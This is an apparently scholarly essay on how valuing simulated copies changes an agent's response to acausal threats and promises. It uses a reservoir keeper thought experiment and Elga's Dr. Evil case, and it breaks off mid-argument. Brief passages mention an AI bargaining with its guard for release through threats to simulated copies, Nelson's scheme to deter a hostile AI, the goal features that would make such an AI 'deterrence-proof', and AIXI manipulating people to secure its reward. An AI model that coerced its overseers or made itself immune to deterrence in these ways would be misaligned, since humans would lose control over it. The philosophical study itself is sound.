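# How valuing copies changes an agent's response to threats and promises made through simulation

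## Copies, simulations and offers made without contact

Someone who can simulate an agent in full detail can try to influence it by running many copies of it, giving each copy a decision to make, and treating that copy well or badly depending on what it decides. Even if no signal from the simulator can reach the agent, the agent may change its behaviour if it can work out that the copies exist and if their treatment gives it a reason to act.

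Suppose a reservoir keeper has good reason to think that a distant simulator wants her sluice open and has built 999 copies of her. Each copy is in a control room that looks like hers, with her memories up to this minute and the same reason for suspicion. Any copy that leaves its sluice shut will suffer for a week. The original keeper lives in the outer world, the level of reality that nobody simulates, where the simulator cannot touch her. Her sluice holds back actual water, and opening it would deprive farms downstream of a season's supply, whereas a copy opening its sluice would only change some values in a computer's memory. The original and her 999 copies are all now wondering what to do, in the same words.

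In the best-known version of the case, the simulator is an AI system bargaining with its guard for release from a locked computer. The reasoning is much the same whoever runs the copies.

### Which instance am I?

The keeper could learn everything else, including how many copies exist, where the computer stands and what the farms would lose, and she still would not know which of the thousand she is. This is called self-locating uncertainty, and it can remain even when someone knows every fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates it with a case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is.

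This kind of ignorance affects what people do. In another case from the same entry, the philosopher John Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. His beliefs about that shopper are all true, but he stops and rearranges his cart only when he realises that he is that shopper.

The keeper and her copies differ in nothing that any of them can observe, unlike Lewis's gods, who live on different mountains and throw down different things. She can pinch her arm, recite her childhood address or inspect the walls for flaws, and every copy that does the same gets the same result. A perfect copy is by definition in the same subjective state as the original, and a test that came out differently for the original would put them in different states. She cannot work out whether she is the original by argument either. She may remember sitting down at this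 desk in the morning, before anyone could have copied her, and conclude that she must be the original. But every copy has the same memory and draws the same conclusion, so 999 of the 1,000 are wrong.

Even an imperfect copy can be unable to tell that it is a copy. If its desk is the wrong colour, it can't detect the error because it has no access to the original's desk. But errors in how the copy reasons make it a less reliable predictor of the original, since it may decide differently.

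Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, distinguishes hypotheses about the objective world from hypotheses about which observer in that world one is. Whether the simulator exists is a question about the objective world, and q is the probability that it does. Which instance the keeper is, given that the simulator exists and runs N copies, is a self-locating question. Under that condition, if she spreads her belief evenly over the instances, her credence (degree of belief) that she is a copy is N/(N + 1), or 999 in 1,000 when N = 999.

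Philosophers disagree about how N should affect her confidence that the simulator exists. Carlsmith defends the self-indication assumption, which makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of observers in one's own situation. If the keeper starts with q at one in a thousand, this assumption and the 999 possible copies raise her credence in being a copy to about a half. If she instead leaves q unchanged and divides it among the instances, that credence is about one in a thousand. This difference could easily decide what she does. Carlsmith himself finds the assumption hard to apply to the real world, because it seems to make one certain of living in an infinite universe.

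Copying also causes a problem for updating beliefs. If the keeper knows on Monday that the copying will happen overnight, she is still certain that day that she is the original. On Tuesday she should be less sure, even though she has learned nothing new about the world. Conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences, cannot produce that change, because anything it makes certain stays certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending for self-locating beliefs, and describes several rival amendments.

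The thousand copies of the reservoir keeper are assumed for a thought experiment. The usual reason for taking such copies seriously outside one is Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. Bostrom assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of such simulations with a small fraction of its resources. He argues that, if so, at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our stage reach maturity, almost no mature civilisations are interested in simulating their ancestors, or almost all observers with experiences like ours are simulated. Anyone who accepts the third claim, and has no special evidence about her own case, should think she is almost certainly simulated.

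Carlsmith notes that the reasoning is not airtight. For example, the civilisations that never run simulations might be by far the most populous, in which case most observers would be unsimulated. In 2008, Bostrom put his own credence in being simulated at around 20 per cent. A much lower credence would be enough for the keeper, but she also needs a reason to think that a simulator wants anything from her in particular, and Bostrom's argument does not provide one.

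### Trade between parties who never meet

Nobody has written to the keeper, so she would have to infer any demand. The idea that such an inference could support a bargain comes from the literature on acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes this as a bargain between parties who may be unable to exchange messages or influence one another at all. Each works out what the other would like and provides it, and both end up better off. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls such trade speculative, which seems fair.

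The idea grew out of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cannot talk each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both end up worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. Now let each player predict the other reliably. A player who cooperates only with those she expects to cooperate on the same terms gives the other player a motive to be such a person, and the other player's identical stance gives her the same motive. (If each predicted by running a full simulation of the other, that simulation would have to contain a simulation of the first player, and so on without end. They need some shortcut, such as a proof about how the other reasons.)

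One objection is that either player could cheat by backing out at the last moment, once the other has committed. A reply on LessWrong is that a good enough predictor would foresee this and never commit. The reply is right about such a predictor, but it makes the arrangement depend entirely on the quality of the prediction.

The parties need not resemble each other or want the same things. In LessWrong's toy example, one agent values time and another values space, and neither has sent a message or confirmed that the other exists. Either may end up in a universe rich in the resource it has little use for. Suppose each agent has an even chance of landing in either kind of universe, and a universe is worth 10 to the agent whose resource it holds and 1 to the other. An agent that keeps whatever it gets expects 5.5. If both agents hand over the universes that suit the other, each expects 10. If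 the other agent has only a probability p of existing and trading, handing over yields 5 + 5p, which beats 5.5 whenever p exceeds one in ten.

Offers made without contact can work only if each side can predict the other and the weaker side can give the stronger side something it wants. A civilisation that can simulate a thousand people at will may want very little from a reservoir.

A simulator can use a simulation both to predict what an agent will do and to reward or punish it. To predict the keeper's choice, the simulator runs a copy of her and watches what she does with the sluice. In the toy example, each agent rewards the other in the outer world, with resources that the other values wherever they are. A simulator can instead give the other party's copies good or bad experiences, even if it owns nothing that the original would recognise as goods. The relation also becomes lopsided,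 because the simulator can run the keeper, but she cannot run the simulator and has to work out its terms by reasoning. An offer that works because the agent can infer it and the simulator can predict the agent's answer is called an acausal offer.

### Threats and promises

Acausal offers can be threats or promises, judged against a baseline in which the simulator leaves the agent alone. By the agent's own values, a threat makes refusing worse than this baseline, and a promise makes complying better than it. Let c be what the original loses by complying, here the farms' water. A simulator makes a threat if it inflicts a harm h on every copy that refuses, and a promise if it gives a benefit b to every copy that complies. It can do both at once.

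Philosophers have argued for decades over which baseline separates coercive threats from offers. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes Robert Nozick's 1969 account, in which a proposal is a threat if it would make the consequences of an action worse than in the "normal and expected course of events". According to the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is unstable, because a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which excludes the proposer's own contribution from the comparison.

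The two tests can give opposite results for simulated copies. Suppose a simulator gives each copy a pleasant afternoon and will switch off any copy that leaves the sluice shut. The copy expects the afternoon to continue, so by Nozick's test she faces a threat. Without the simulator, however, there would be no afternoon and no copy. Measured against that baseline, refusal makes nothing worse, and the proposal is a promise that gives compliant copies more than defiant ones. "Left alone" is best read in Frankfurt's way, as the simulator running no copies at all, because that is the alternative the simulator actually has. The awkward result is that a simulator can bring someone into existence, bargain with her survival, and still count as having made only a promise. Many people would call that coercive, and the baseline does not show that they are wrong, since it only determines how gains and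 losses are counted.

The accounting matters because hurting copies does not in itself benefit a simulator. If it foresees that the keeper will leave the sluice shut whatever it threatens, it has little reason to build the suffering copies. It also has no reason to make promises if it foresees that she will ignore them all, and she then loses out on whatever they would have brought her.

### Three ways of deciding

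What the keeper does also depends on how she connects her choice with the simulator's forecast. Three theories treat that connection differently, as Newcomb's problem shows. In it, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has set out two closed boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the large box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take only the large box or both boxes.

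Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The large box already contains the money or it doesn't, and taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000 either way. The agent therefore takes both and usually ends up with $1,000 in total.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news about the world. Leaving the small box is strong evidence that the large one is full, so the agent leaves it, expecting $990,000 rather than the $11,000 it would expect from taking both.

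Updateless decision theory tells an agent to choose a policy as if it had not yet learned which situation it is in, and then to follow that policy. When the boxes are closed, an updateless agent leaves the $1,000, as an evidential agent does. The two agents choose differently when the large box is made of glass and the predictor fills it only for someone who would still leave the small box after seeing the million. An evidential agent that sees the million already knows the large box is full, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so such an agent seldom sees the million. The updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even when it sees the million, because that policy has an expected value of about $990,000 before the agent looks, compared with about $11,000 for a policy of taking both.

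Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running one perfect copy of the agent in front of simulated boxes. Even a causal agent must then consider that it may be the copy, whose choice determines whether the original's large box is filled. Say it gives that possibility a credence of one half. If it cares about the original's bank balance, it leaves the small box, because doing so has an even chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 and an even chance of costing $1,000. If it cares only about what happens to the instance it is, it takes both boxes, because filling the original's box does nothing for it. The decision theory and credences are the same in both cases, and only the values differ.

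The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in passing that values, like beliefs, can be self-locating. Values can also differ over whether simulated experience counts at all. For example, two keepers at two reservoirs might each face the same simulator with the same 999 copies. They agree on q and on the odds of being a copy, and they use the same decision theory. One cares only about the outer world, where the farms are. The other cares about every instance's suffering wherever it occurs, so for that keeper 999 weeks of suffering are at stake. The two can therefore respond differently to the same offer, and the question is which offers influence each keeper and why.

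## Two ways to value what happens to copies

The keeper who cares only about the outer world has outer-world utility, so a copy matters to her only through its effects there. The keeper who minds every instance's suffering has instantiation-weighted utility, which counts an experience once for each instance that has it. These names are descriptive, and writers on the subject use several others.

To put the difference exactly, let o stand for everything that happens in the outer world, leaving out the contents of any simulation. Outer-world utility is any function of o alone:

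U = V(o)

The simulator's computer is an object in the outer world, so V can depend on the room it fills, the power it draws and any result it prints that somebody acts on, but not on whether the minds it runs are happy. If two histories differ only inside the computer, where the copies have a good week in one and a bad week in the other, an agent with outer-world utility is indifferent between them. She may still care about experience in the outer world, since V can give any weight to the thirst of farmers there.

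For instantiation-weighted utility, list the experiences of everyone the agent counts, with a separate entry for each copy. Let v(eᵢ) be how good or bad experience eᵢ is for whoever has it, and wᵢ the weight that entry carries:

U = Σ wᵢ v(eᵢ)

In the simplest version every weight is 1, so a week of suffering that 200 copies each go through counts 200 times. Neither formula contains a credence. The keeper's estimate that she is probably a copy is a belief, and the weight she gives a copy's suffering is a preference, so either could change without the other.

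If the keeper's whole valley is running on somebody's computer, V concerns only what happens in the outer world, a level she has never seen. Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, noticed early that such values can make a threat ineffective. He wanted to deter a hostile AI by making it suspect that it was in a simulation, and he listed the features that would make an AI "deterrence-proof". One of them was a goal that refers to things explicitly defined as "outside any simulation".

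Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sorts agents by their attitude to their own copies, using different terms from those here. His "non-indexical" agent serves a single cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips or awaiting the Messiah, and its own pleasure is secondary. An indexical is a word like "my", which refers to different things for different speakers. Armstrong's altruists add up or average everyone's wellbeing, and their "copy-altruistic" variants do so only for their own copies. His selfish agent cares about no other version of itself. Two selfish copies are like his example of two nationalists in different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". The nationalists agree on the wording but want different things, and each copy likewise wants the good week for itself.

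Armstrong's altruists and copy-altruists have instantiation-weighted utility if they count simulated experience. His non-indexical agents often have outer-world utility, but some don't, because their causes can be advanced inside a simulation. A selfish agent fits neither formula, because it cares about only one entry in the list. It can't tell which entry that is, so it still needs its credences about which entry is its own.

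Another pair of labels is "solipsistic" and "accomplishment" benefits. A perfect simulation can supply a solipsistic benefit as well as the outer world can, but an accomplishment benefit requires some change in the world that runs the simulation. The distinction is useful, but "solipsistic" is an odd word for a category that includes concern for the suffering of simulated strangers.

### The same threat to both keepers

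Let one copy's week of suffering count as one unit of harm, so h = 1. The farms' loss from an open sluice is as bad as a hundred such weeks, so c = 100. The simulator offers no reward, so b = 0. Suppose both keepers know that the simulator exists, how many copies it runs, and that the simulated farms have nobody in them.

The original and her copies reason identically from identical premises, so they all choose alike. Armstrong calls such a restriction on joint decisions a linking. It leaves two outcomes to compare. If all of them open their sluices, the farms lose c and each copy gains b, which comes to Nb − c. If all of them leave the sluices shut, the farms lose nothing and each copy suffers h, which comes to −Nh. The instantiation-weighted keeper therefore complies when Nb − c is greater than −Nh, or

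N(b + h) > c

With 50 copies, refusing means a loss of 50 and complying means a loss of 100, so she refuses. With 200 copies, refusing means a loss of 200, so she complies and opens the sluice. With exactly 100, she is indifferent. The simulator can therefore change her decision by buying hardware to run more copies, without treating any copy more cruelly.

The outer-world keeper makes the same comparison but leaves out the copies' entries. She loses 100 by complying and nothing by refusing, so she refuses at every N. Her copies refuse too. A copy who suspects she is a copy still cares about the farms in the outer world, and V does not include her own week of suffering, so she has no reason to wish that the original had given in. These values are extreme, though people who have endured torture rather than betray a town come fairly close to them.

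Suppose the simulator fills each simulated valley with farmers who can suffer from a drought as the farmers outside do, instead of leaving it empty. Every copy who opens her sluice then also inflicts a loss of 100, so complying causes a total loss of (N + 1)c instead of c. The instantiation-weighted keeper complies only if N(b + h) exceeds (N + 1)c. Adding copies hardly helps the simulator, because this condition can't be met unless b + h is larger than c. A simulator that wants leverage over her therefore has good reason to leave the valleys empty and to make sure she can infer that they are.

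### Payment in the outer world

The simulator could pay in a different currency. For each copy that opens her sluice, it does something in the outer world that the keeper values by an amount x, such as irrigating dry farmland near its own computer. The outer-world keeper now compares Nx − c with zero, and complies when

Nx > c

An agent who cares only about the total her copies earn accepts either an offer that pays 1 to each of two hundred copies or one that pays 200 to a single copy. She has no preference between them, because both bring in 200. Armstrong does a similar sum for a non-indexical agent who will wake up either once or twice and face the same bet each time. Any profit goes to the common cause, so if the agent wakes twice, it adds the gains from both wakings.

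The simulator can reward the keeper this way only if she cares about what happens where the simulator is. The offer can influence her if she cares about dry farmland anywhere, but not if she cares only about her own valley, because the simulator can't send water there.

The instantiation-weighted keeper will also accept irrigation if it benefits people who live on the land, because her sum includes them. She places no value on a benefit that nobody experiences. If the simulator offered to restore a glacier that no one will ever visit, she would not be swayed, though a keeper who values glaciers for their own sake might be.

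| Offer, with c = 100 | Instantiation-weighted keeper | Outer-world keeper who values farms and glaciers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 copies, each suffers 1 for refusing | Refuses | Refuses |
| 200 copies, each suffers 1 for refusing | Complies | Refuses |
| 200 copies, each earns 1 for farmers in the outer world | Complies | Complies |
| 1 copy, earns 200 for farmers in the outer world | Complies | Complies |
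| 200 copies, each earns 1 for an unvisited glacier | Refuses | Complies |

Most people probably fall between the two keepers, giving simulated suffering some weight but less than suffering outside. If that weight is a constant w, the condition for giving in to the threat becomes wN(b + h) > c. At a weight of one thousandth, the simulator needs more than 100,000 copies instead of more than 100. A fixed discount therefore makes the threat harder to make but doesn't block it, and if copies take little compute to run, the difference may be small.

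### Whether a second identical experience adds anything

So far the sum has counted 200 copies in the same state as if they were 200 strangers. Someone could object that there is only one experience, running in 200 places. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls that view Unification. He defends the opposite view, Duplication, on which two brains in identical states have two experiences, even though the experiences feel the same.

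One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no reason not to make it, at least on hedonistic grounds. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched, and he thinks the problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as cosmological data suggested it probably was. Every possible brain state would then occur somewhere whatever anyone did, so if Unification were true, nobody could ever cause any pain.

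On an internet mailing list, a contributor signing as Bruno called that last step "wishful thinking". He has a point, since a view's bad implications for ethics are not normally evidence against it. Bostrom would reply that the question has no clear content until someone connects it to ethics and to knowledge, so its implications in those areas are fair grounds for choosing an answer.

His argument from knowledge concerns how people learn from observation, so it does not depend on anyone's sympathies. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin and others, through some error, as 3.1. If the true figure is 2.7, vastly more observers get 2.7, which is why that reading is good evidence. But under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, no matter how many brains have it. Mistaken readings would then be as common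 as correct ones, and nobody could learn the temperature by measuring it. Someone who accepts Unification needs another account of how people learn from observation in an infinite universe.

The main opponent Bostrom found in print was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines you unconscious beside your duplicate while the two bodies gradually exchange parts. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end you apparently have. He concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies to a version of this argument. He says it concerns who is who, and that however one answers that question, there are two working brains at every moment of the exchange, each with its own experience.

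Even if Bostrom is right about how many experiences there are, the keeper might not value them all equally. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, which runs as 100 identical copies in separate places with no contact between them. The money for the servers is running out. Under option A, the operators shut down 99 copies and maintain the last one until the end of the universe. Under option B, they accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, so a utilitarian who adds up copies is indifferent. Wei Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. On this intuition, extra identical copies add little value as long as one survives.

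Wei Dai admits that the intuition has limits. If some theories of physics are right, near-copies of everyone exist in other quantum branches, yet nobody takes this as a reason to be relaxed about dying. The post doesn't explain why the intuition should fail in this case.

The commenters disagree. One prefers the gamble because it avoids certainly killing 99 people. Another suggests that those who choose A are only averse to risk. The reply is that this assumes what it has to explain, since people are careful with money because their hundredth dollar is worth less to them than their first, and whether the same is true of the hundredth copy is the point in dispute. A third supposes that 50 further copies are safe on someone else's servers. Anyone who thinks extra copies add nothing should then be content for the operators to switch off all 100 and spend the money on a good time. The commenter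 is not, and takes this to show that extra copies do count. On the other side, if eight people had to die from a group of nine identical Bobs and one Alice, hardly anyone would choose the eight at random.

The intuition that each additional copy matters less than the last would considerably change the keeper's calculation. Suppose the suffering of N identical copies is as bad as that of √N separate people. The threat then works when √N(b + h) exceeds c, so with the same figures the simulator needs more than 10,000 copies. On full Unification, N identical weeks count as one week, so the threat fails however many copies the simulator runs.

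But the simulator can easily get round this. The copies need to match the original only until they have decided. After that, the simulator can give each copy a slightly different week, for example by playing a different tune through the wall, so that there are 200 distinct experiences even on Unification. This is harder if the keeper also discounts experiences for being similar, because the simulator would then have to devise 200 substantially different kinds of bad week, but it seems able to do that too.

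### Adding, averaging and sharing

An agent can also average experiences instead of adding them. In the basic case, this doesn't change the keeper's decision. The same number of copies and farmers exists whether she complies or refuses, so averaging over all of them divides both totals by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. She still complies when N(b + h) > c.

Averaging does matter when the offer changes how many individuals there are. Suppose a keeper counts only herself and her copies, and that her life stands at 10. The simulator has worked out her answer without running her, and if she will give up 1 it will create nine copies with lives worth 5 each. The total rises from 10 to 54, so a keeper who adds should accept. The average falls from 10 to 5.4, so a keeper who averages should refuse. For the first keeper the offer is a promise. The second would be worse off complying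 than if the simulator had left her alone, so for her it promises nothing. (Totals and averages also come apart when the agent is unsure which of several worlds is actual.)

A commenter on Wei Dai's post proposes a third arrangement, with elections in mind. If every copy of a digital person had a full vote and full moral weight, anyone could gain influence by copying themselves, and they obviously would. The commenter would have all the copies of a person share that one person's weight. Applied to the keeper, this gives each of the N + 1 instances a weight of 1/(N + 1), while the farmers keep their full weight. She now complies only if

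N(b + h)/(N + 1) > c

The fraction N/(N + 1) never reaches 1, so even a million copies who each stand to suffer 1 cannot outweigh a loss of 100 to the farms. The simulator would have to threaten each copy with more than 100 units of suffering. This rule is the most effective protection for a keeper who still cares about simulated experience, but it works only if the loss falls on other people. If the original bore the whole loss, it would shrink by the same factor as the copies' suffering, and the old threshold would return. The rule's appeal is also unrelated to how much anyone suffers. It makes copying useless as a way to gain influence, but the two-hundredth copy's week hurts as much as it did before.

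### Measures other than the number of copies

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" experience as one. They say the amount might also vary in other ways. The same subject could have an experience repeatedly or for longer, and the computer could carry out the relevant computation more or less unambiguously. Some theories of physics or of self-locating belief would also give certain instances more weight than others, in one version according to how short a description can pick them out.

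If duration counts, threatening one copy with 200 weeks of suffering is as serious as threatening 200 copies with one week each. Bostrom and Shulman measure duration as the subject experiences it, so running the same computation in half the time yields the same amount of experience. On this measure, a fast computer could produce the 200 weeks of suffering in an afternoon. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether subjective or objective duration should count. If objective duration counted, the simulator could run its computer so slowly that one second of pain took 200 weeks to compute, and the keeper would have to treat that second as 200 weeks of suffering. This strange result seems a good reason to prefer the subjective measure.

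The weights need not be whole numbers, either. Bostrom describes a computer built from components that each give the right output only with some probability. By luck, it may pass through exactly the same states as a reliable computer. He argues that any cutoff in reliability below which the experience vanishes would be arbitrary, so the quantity of experience must fade gradually, perhaps to 0.85 of a mind, while its quality stays the same. Two hundred copies on machines that each yield 0.4 of a mind would count as 80 minds, so a keeper whose threshold is 100 would refuse.

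In another of Bostrom's cases, an engineer splits every wire and component of a computer lengthwise with insulation while it runs a simulated mind. Once the two halves can no longer affect each other, they could behave differently if they received different inputs, and Bostrom concludes that there are now two minds. A simulator could apparently double its threat this way. It is hard to believe that this also doubles the keeper's reasons for opening the sluice, but denying it means giving up either Duplication or the practice of counting every experience equally.

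### Goals near the boundary

Some goals are difficult to place, and it can make a large difference to the simulator which side of the line they fall on.

Discussion of Nelson's proposal to deter a hostile AI includes the case of a machine whose only goal is to see one finite calculation completed, such as a test of whether a particular enormous number is prime. If a copy of the machine finishes the calculation inside a simulation, the simulator's hardware has really done the calculation. The machine therefore does not have outer-world utility, since what happens inside the simulation can decide whether its goal is met. It doesn't count experiences either. Its goal is also satiable, which means that limited resources can meet it in full. Once somebody has done the calculation, doing it another 200 times adds nothing.

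If the machine cares only that the calculation gets done somewhere, the number of copies makes no difference. Suppose the original has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if it refuses the simulator's demand and no chance if it complies. The simulator runs one copy, lets it finish if it complies and switches it off if it refuses. The calculation is certain to get done somewhere if the machine complies, but has only a 90 per cent chance if it refuses, so the machine complies even with only one copy. If the original were certain to finish unaided, the machine would gain nothing by complying, however many copies the simulator switched off. The simulator's offer is a promise, a kind of insurance, because refusing leaves the machine as well off as it would have been without the simulator.

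Small differences in a machine's goal can change how it values what happens to its copies. A machine that wants the result engraved on a rock outside any simulation has outer-world utility. One that wants to be the instance that finishes is selfish, and being switched off may be a serious threat to it.

The paperclip maximiser, a stock example in writing about AI, wants as many paperclips to exist as possible. If simulated paperclips don't count towards that goal and the simulator offers no reward in the outer world, the maximiser can reason that it is either in the outer world, where refusing gets it more paperclips, or in a simulation, where nothing it does will change their number. It therefore loses nothing by acting as the original. If simulated paperclips do count, the simulator can use them as a reward, and N(b + h) > c applies again, with paperclips in place of experiences. Armstrong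 gives increasing the number of paperclips as an example of a non-indexical goal, but that label fits both a maximiser that counts simulated paperclips and one that doesn't.

The second version also needs a standard for what counts as a simulated paperclip. If a number in a computer's memory is enough, the maximiser can write down a very large number itself, without a simulator. If paperclips must be simulated atom by atom, each one may take far more matter to compute than a real paperclip contains, so the simulator might prefer to make real ones. The offer appeals to both sides only if the standard falls somewhere in between, and the maximiser would have to hold that standard independently of the bargain.

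A simulator can influence even an unselfish agent through her copies if she cares about everyone's experience, simulated or not. Suppose she learns for certain that she is the original, and that the simulator will treat 200 copies of her according to its prediction of what she does next. A selfish agent could now ignore the copies. The altruist would still have 200 weeks of suffering to consider, even though she knows she is not a copy, as long as she is an evidential or updateless agent and so takes account of the link between her choice and the prediction. An equally altruistic agent who cares only about people in the outer world would refuse to comply.

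If the first altruist counts everyone, she also counts whoever is making the offer, a complication Armstrong mentions. A simulator that wants the sluice open presumably gains something from it, and if it can enjoy the gain, its enjoyment belongs in her sum. If the gain were worth more than 100, she would open the sluice even if there were no copies. Armstrong avoids the problem in his own cases by having an unconscious machine offer the bets.

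Finally, an agent might want only to believe that its goal has been met. Nelson (2007), on the blog page headed *Adam Elga on deterrence*, analyses a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward arriving through an input channel. In his story, AIXI tricks people into building robots that will hold down its reward button for ever. It would value reward from a simulator just as much. Similarly, if a keeper wanted only to believe that the farms were thriving, a simulator could satisfy her copies with forged letters from grateful farmers.

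In ordinary life the believer might be hard to tell from a keeper with outer-world utility, since both would read the farmers' letters eagerly. A pill that produces a permanent, groundless conviction that all is well with the farms would distinguish them, because the outer-world keeper would refuse it. Whether the believer has instantiation-weighted utility depends on whose beliefs she cares about. If she wants every instance of herself to be reassured, her utility is instantiation-weighted, and the simulator's leverage grows with the number of copies. AIXI maximizes only the reward on its own channel, so reward that reaches another copy is worth nothing to it. The simulator can influence AIXI only while it assigns some probability to being one of the copies.

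## Threatening a selfish agent through a duplicate: the Dr. Evil case

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a threat to a selfish agent who may be a duplicate, and philosophers have argued over the case since.

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force can't reach him, so it sends him a letter. The letter says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same letter. If Dup performs the actions of shutting down the station and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies or misleads.

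The replica is a physical room, not a simulation, and the offer is not acausal, because the Force sends a letter. Otherwise, Dr. Evil is in the same position as the reservoir keeper with a single copy.

Elga describes two ways Dr. Evil might reason. In the first, he is sure that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in the state he is in now, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and holds out, the Force will torture him. His plan isn't worth that risk, so he surrenders. In the second, which he might have reached before the letter came, he is certain that he is Dr. Evil and that his station is safe. He doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so it doesn't matter to him how many the Force makes. A duplicate would be unlucky enough to be equally certain of being Dr. Evil and wrong.

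The second line of thought combines a value (Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates) with a belief (he will remain certain that he isn't one). Elga objects only to the belief. Even if Dr. Evil doesn't care at all about Dup, he can still surrender out of fear for himself.

### The argument for surrender

The reasoning that Elga endorses has five steps:

1. Dr. Evil and Dup are in the same subjective state, and whoever is reading the letter knows this.
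2. So he should be unsure which of them he is.
3. So he should give the two possibilities equal credence.
4. He would rather abandon his plan than run an even risk of torture.
5. So he should surrender.

Elga argues for steps 2 and 3. He assumes step 4 so that he can examine what Dr. Evil should believe separately from what Dr. Evil values.

To support step 2, Elga uses a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he shouldn't be sure that it is one, because at two he would also remember no earlier waking. People should normally trust their memories, but not when they have reason to think they would have the same memories whichever possibility was true. For example, someone who always forgets within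 five minutes that she was tickled can't conclude that nobody tickled her recently just because she doesn't remember it.

Dr. Evil's memories of growing up don't help either, since Dup has them too. He can still trust them as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil while doubting that it happened to him. Elga compares this to a memory transplant that includes a memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. The recipient can be confident both that somebody once held such a bear and that it wasn't her.

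### Equal credence within one world

Step 3 needs a further principle, because someone can be unsure without being evenly divided. Elga states it in terms of centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one person and one time marked in them. Each amounts to a complete description of somebody's predicament. He calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them are in subjectively indistinguishable states. His indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

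It matters that Elga's principle applies only within a single possible world. A brain in a vat in a different possible world could have exactly your experiences, but the principle doesn't require you to consider yourself as likely to be that brain as to be the person you take yourself to be. Elga thinks that would be absurd. Whole worlds can differ in plausibility, so it is reasonable to give very little credence to a world that contains nothing except one deluded brain, even if no experience could rule it out.

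Dr. Evil can't dismiss Dup in this way, because he already believes that there is a man on the moon and another in the laboratory. Builes develops this thought in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024) to defend a similar principle. Even if one place were somehow simpler or more natural to occupy, somebody has to be in each, so a theory that puts you in one and your twin in the other is no simpler than a theory that swaps you.

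Brains in vats do count if they exist in your own world. Elga recalls a story from the philosopher Hartry Field in which a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is confident that some of the brains are in the same state as him, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is.

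The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his 2004 blog post *Indifference*, considered this a good reason to reject the principle, under which anyone with enough skill and money could make you doubt that you have hands by building brains that share your experiences. He also finds the restriction to one world ad hoc, and asks why sharing a world should matter more than sharing a city. Builes's point seems a fair answer, because two possibilities within one world agree on every fact about that world, while two possibilities in the same city may not. The complaint about the brains is harder to answer, since Elga accepts that consequence.

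### The coin and the coma

Elga also tries to derive equal credence from claims about a coin. In his basic case, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and the two wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan beforehand. Elga asks how confident Al should be, on waking, that he is Al.

Elga then adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al whichever way it lands. Because the coin makes no difference to the duplication, it shouldn't affect Al's opinion about who he is. It does give him four possibilities to consider instead of two. Let HA be the possibility that the coin landed heads and he is Al, and HD the possibility that it landed heads and he is the duplicate. TA and TD are the same two possibilities with tails. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences:

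(1) P(heads) = 0.1

(2) P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1

(3) P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1

The first claim holds because Al knew the coin's chance and has learned nothing about how it landed. The second holds because learning that he is Al shouldn't change his credence in heads, since the duplication happens the same way after heads as after tails. The third, which Elga acknowledges is controversial, is that his credence in heads should still be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

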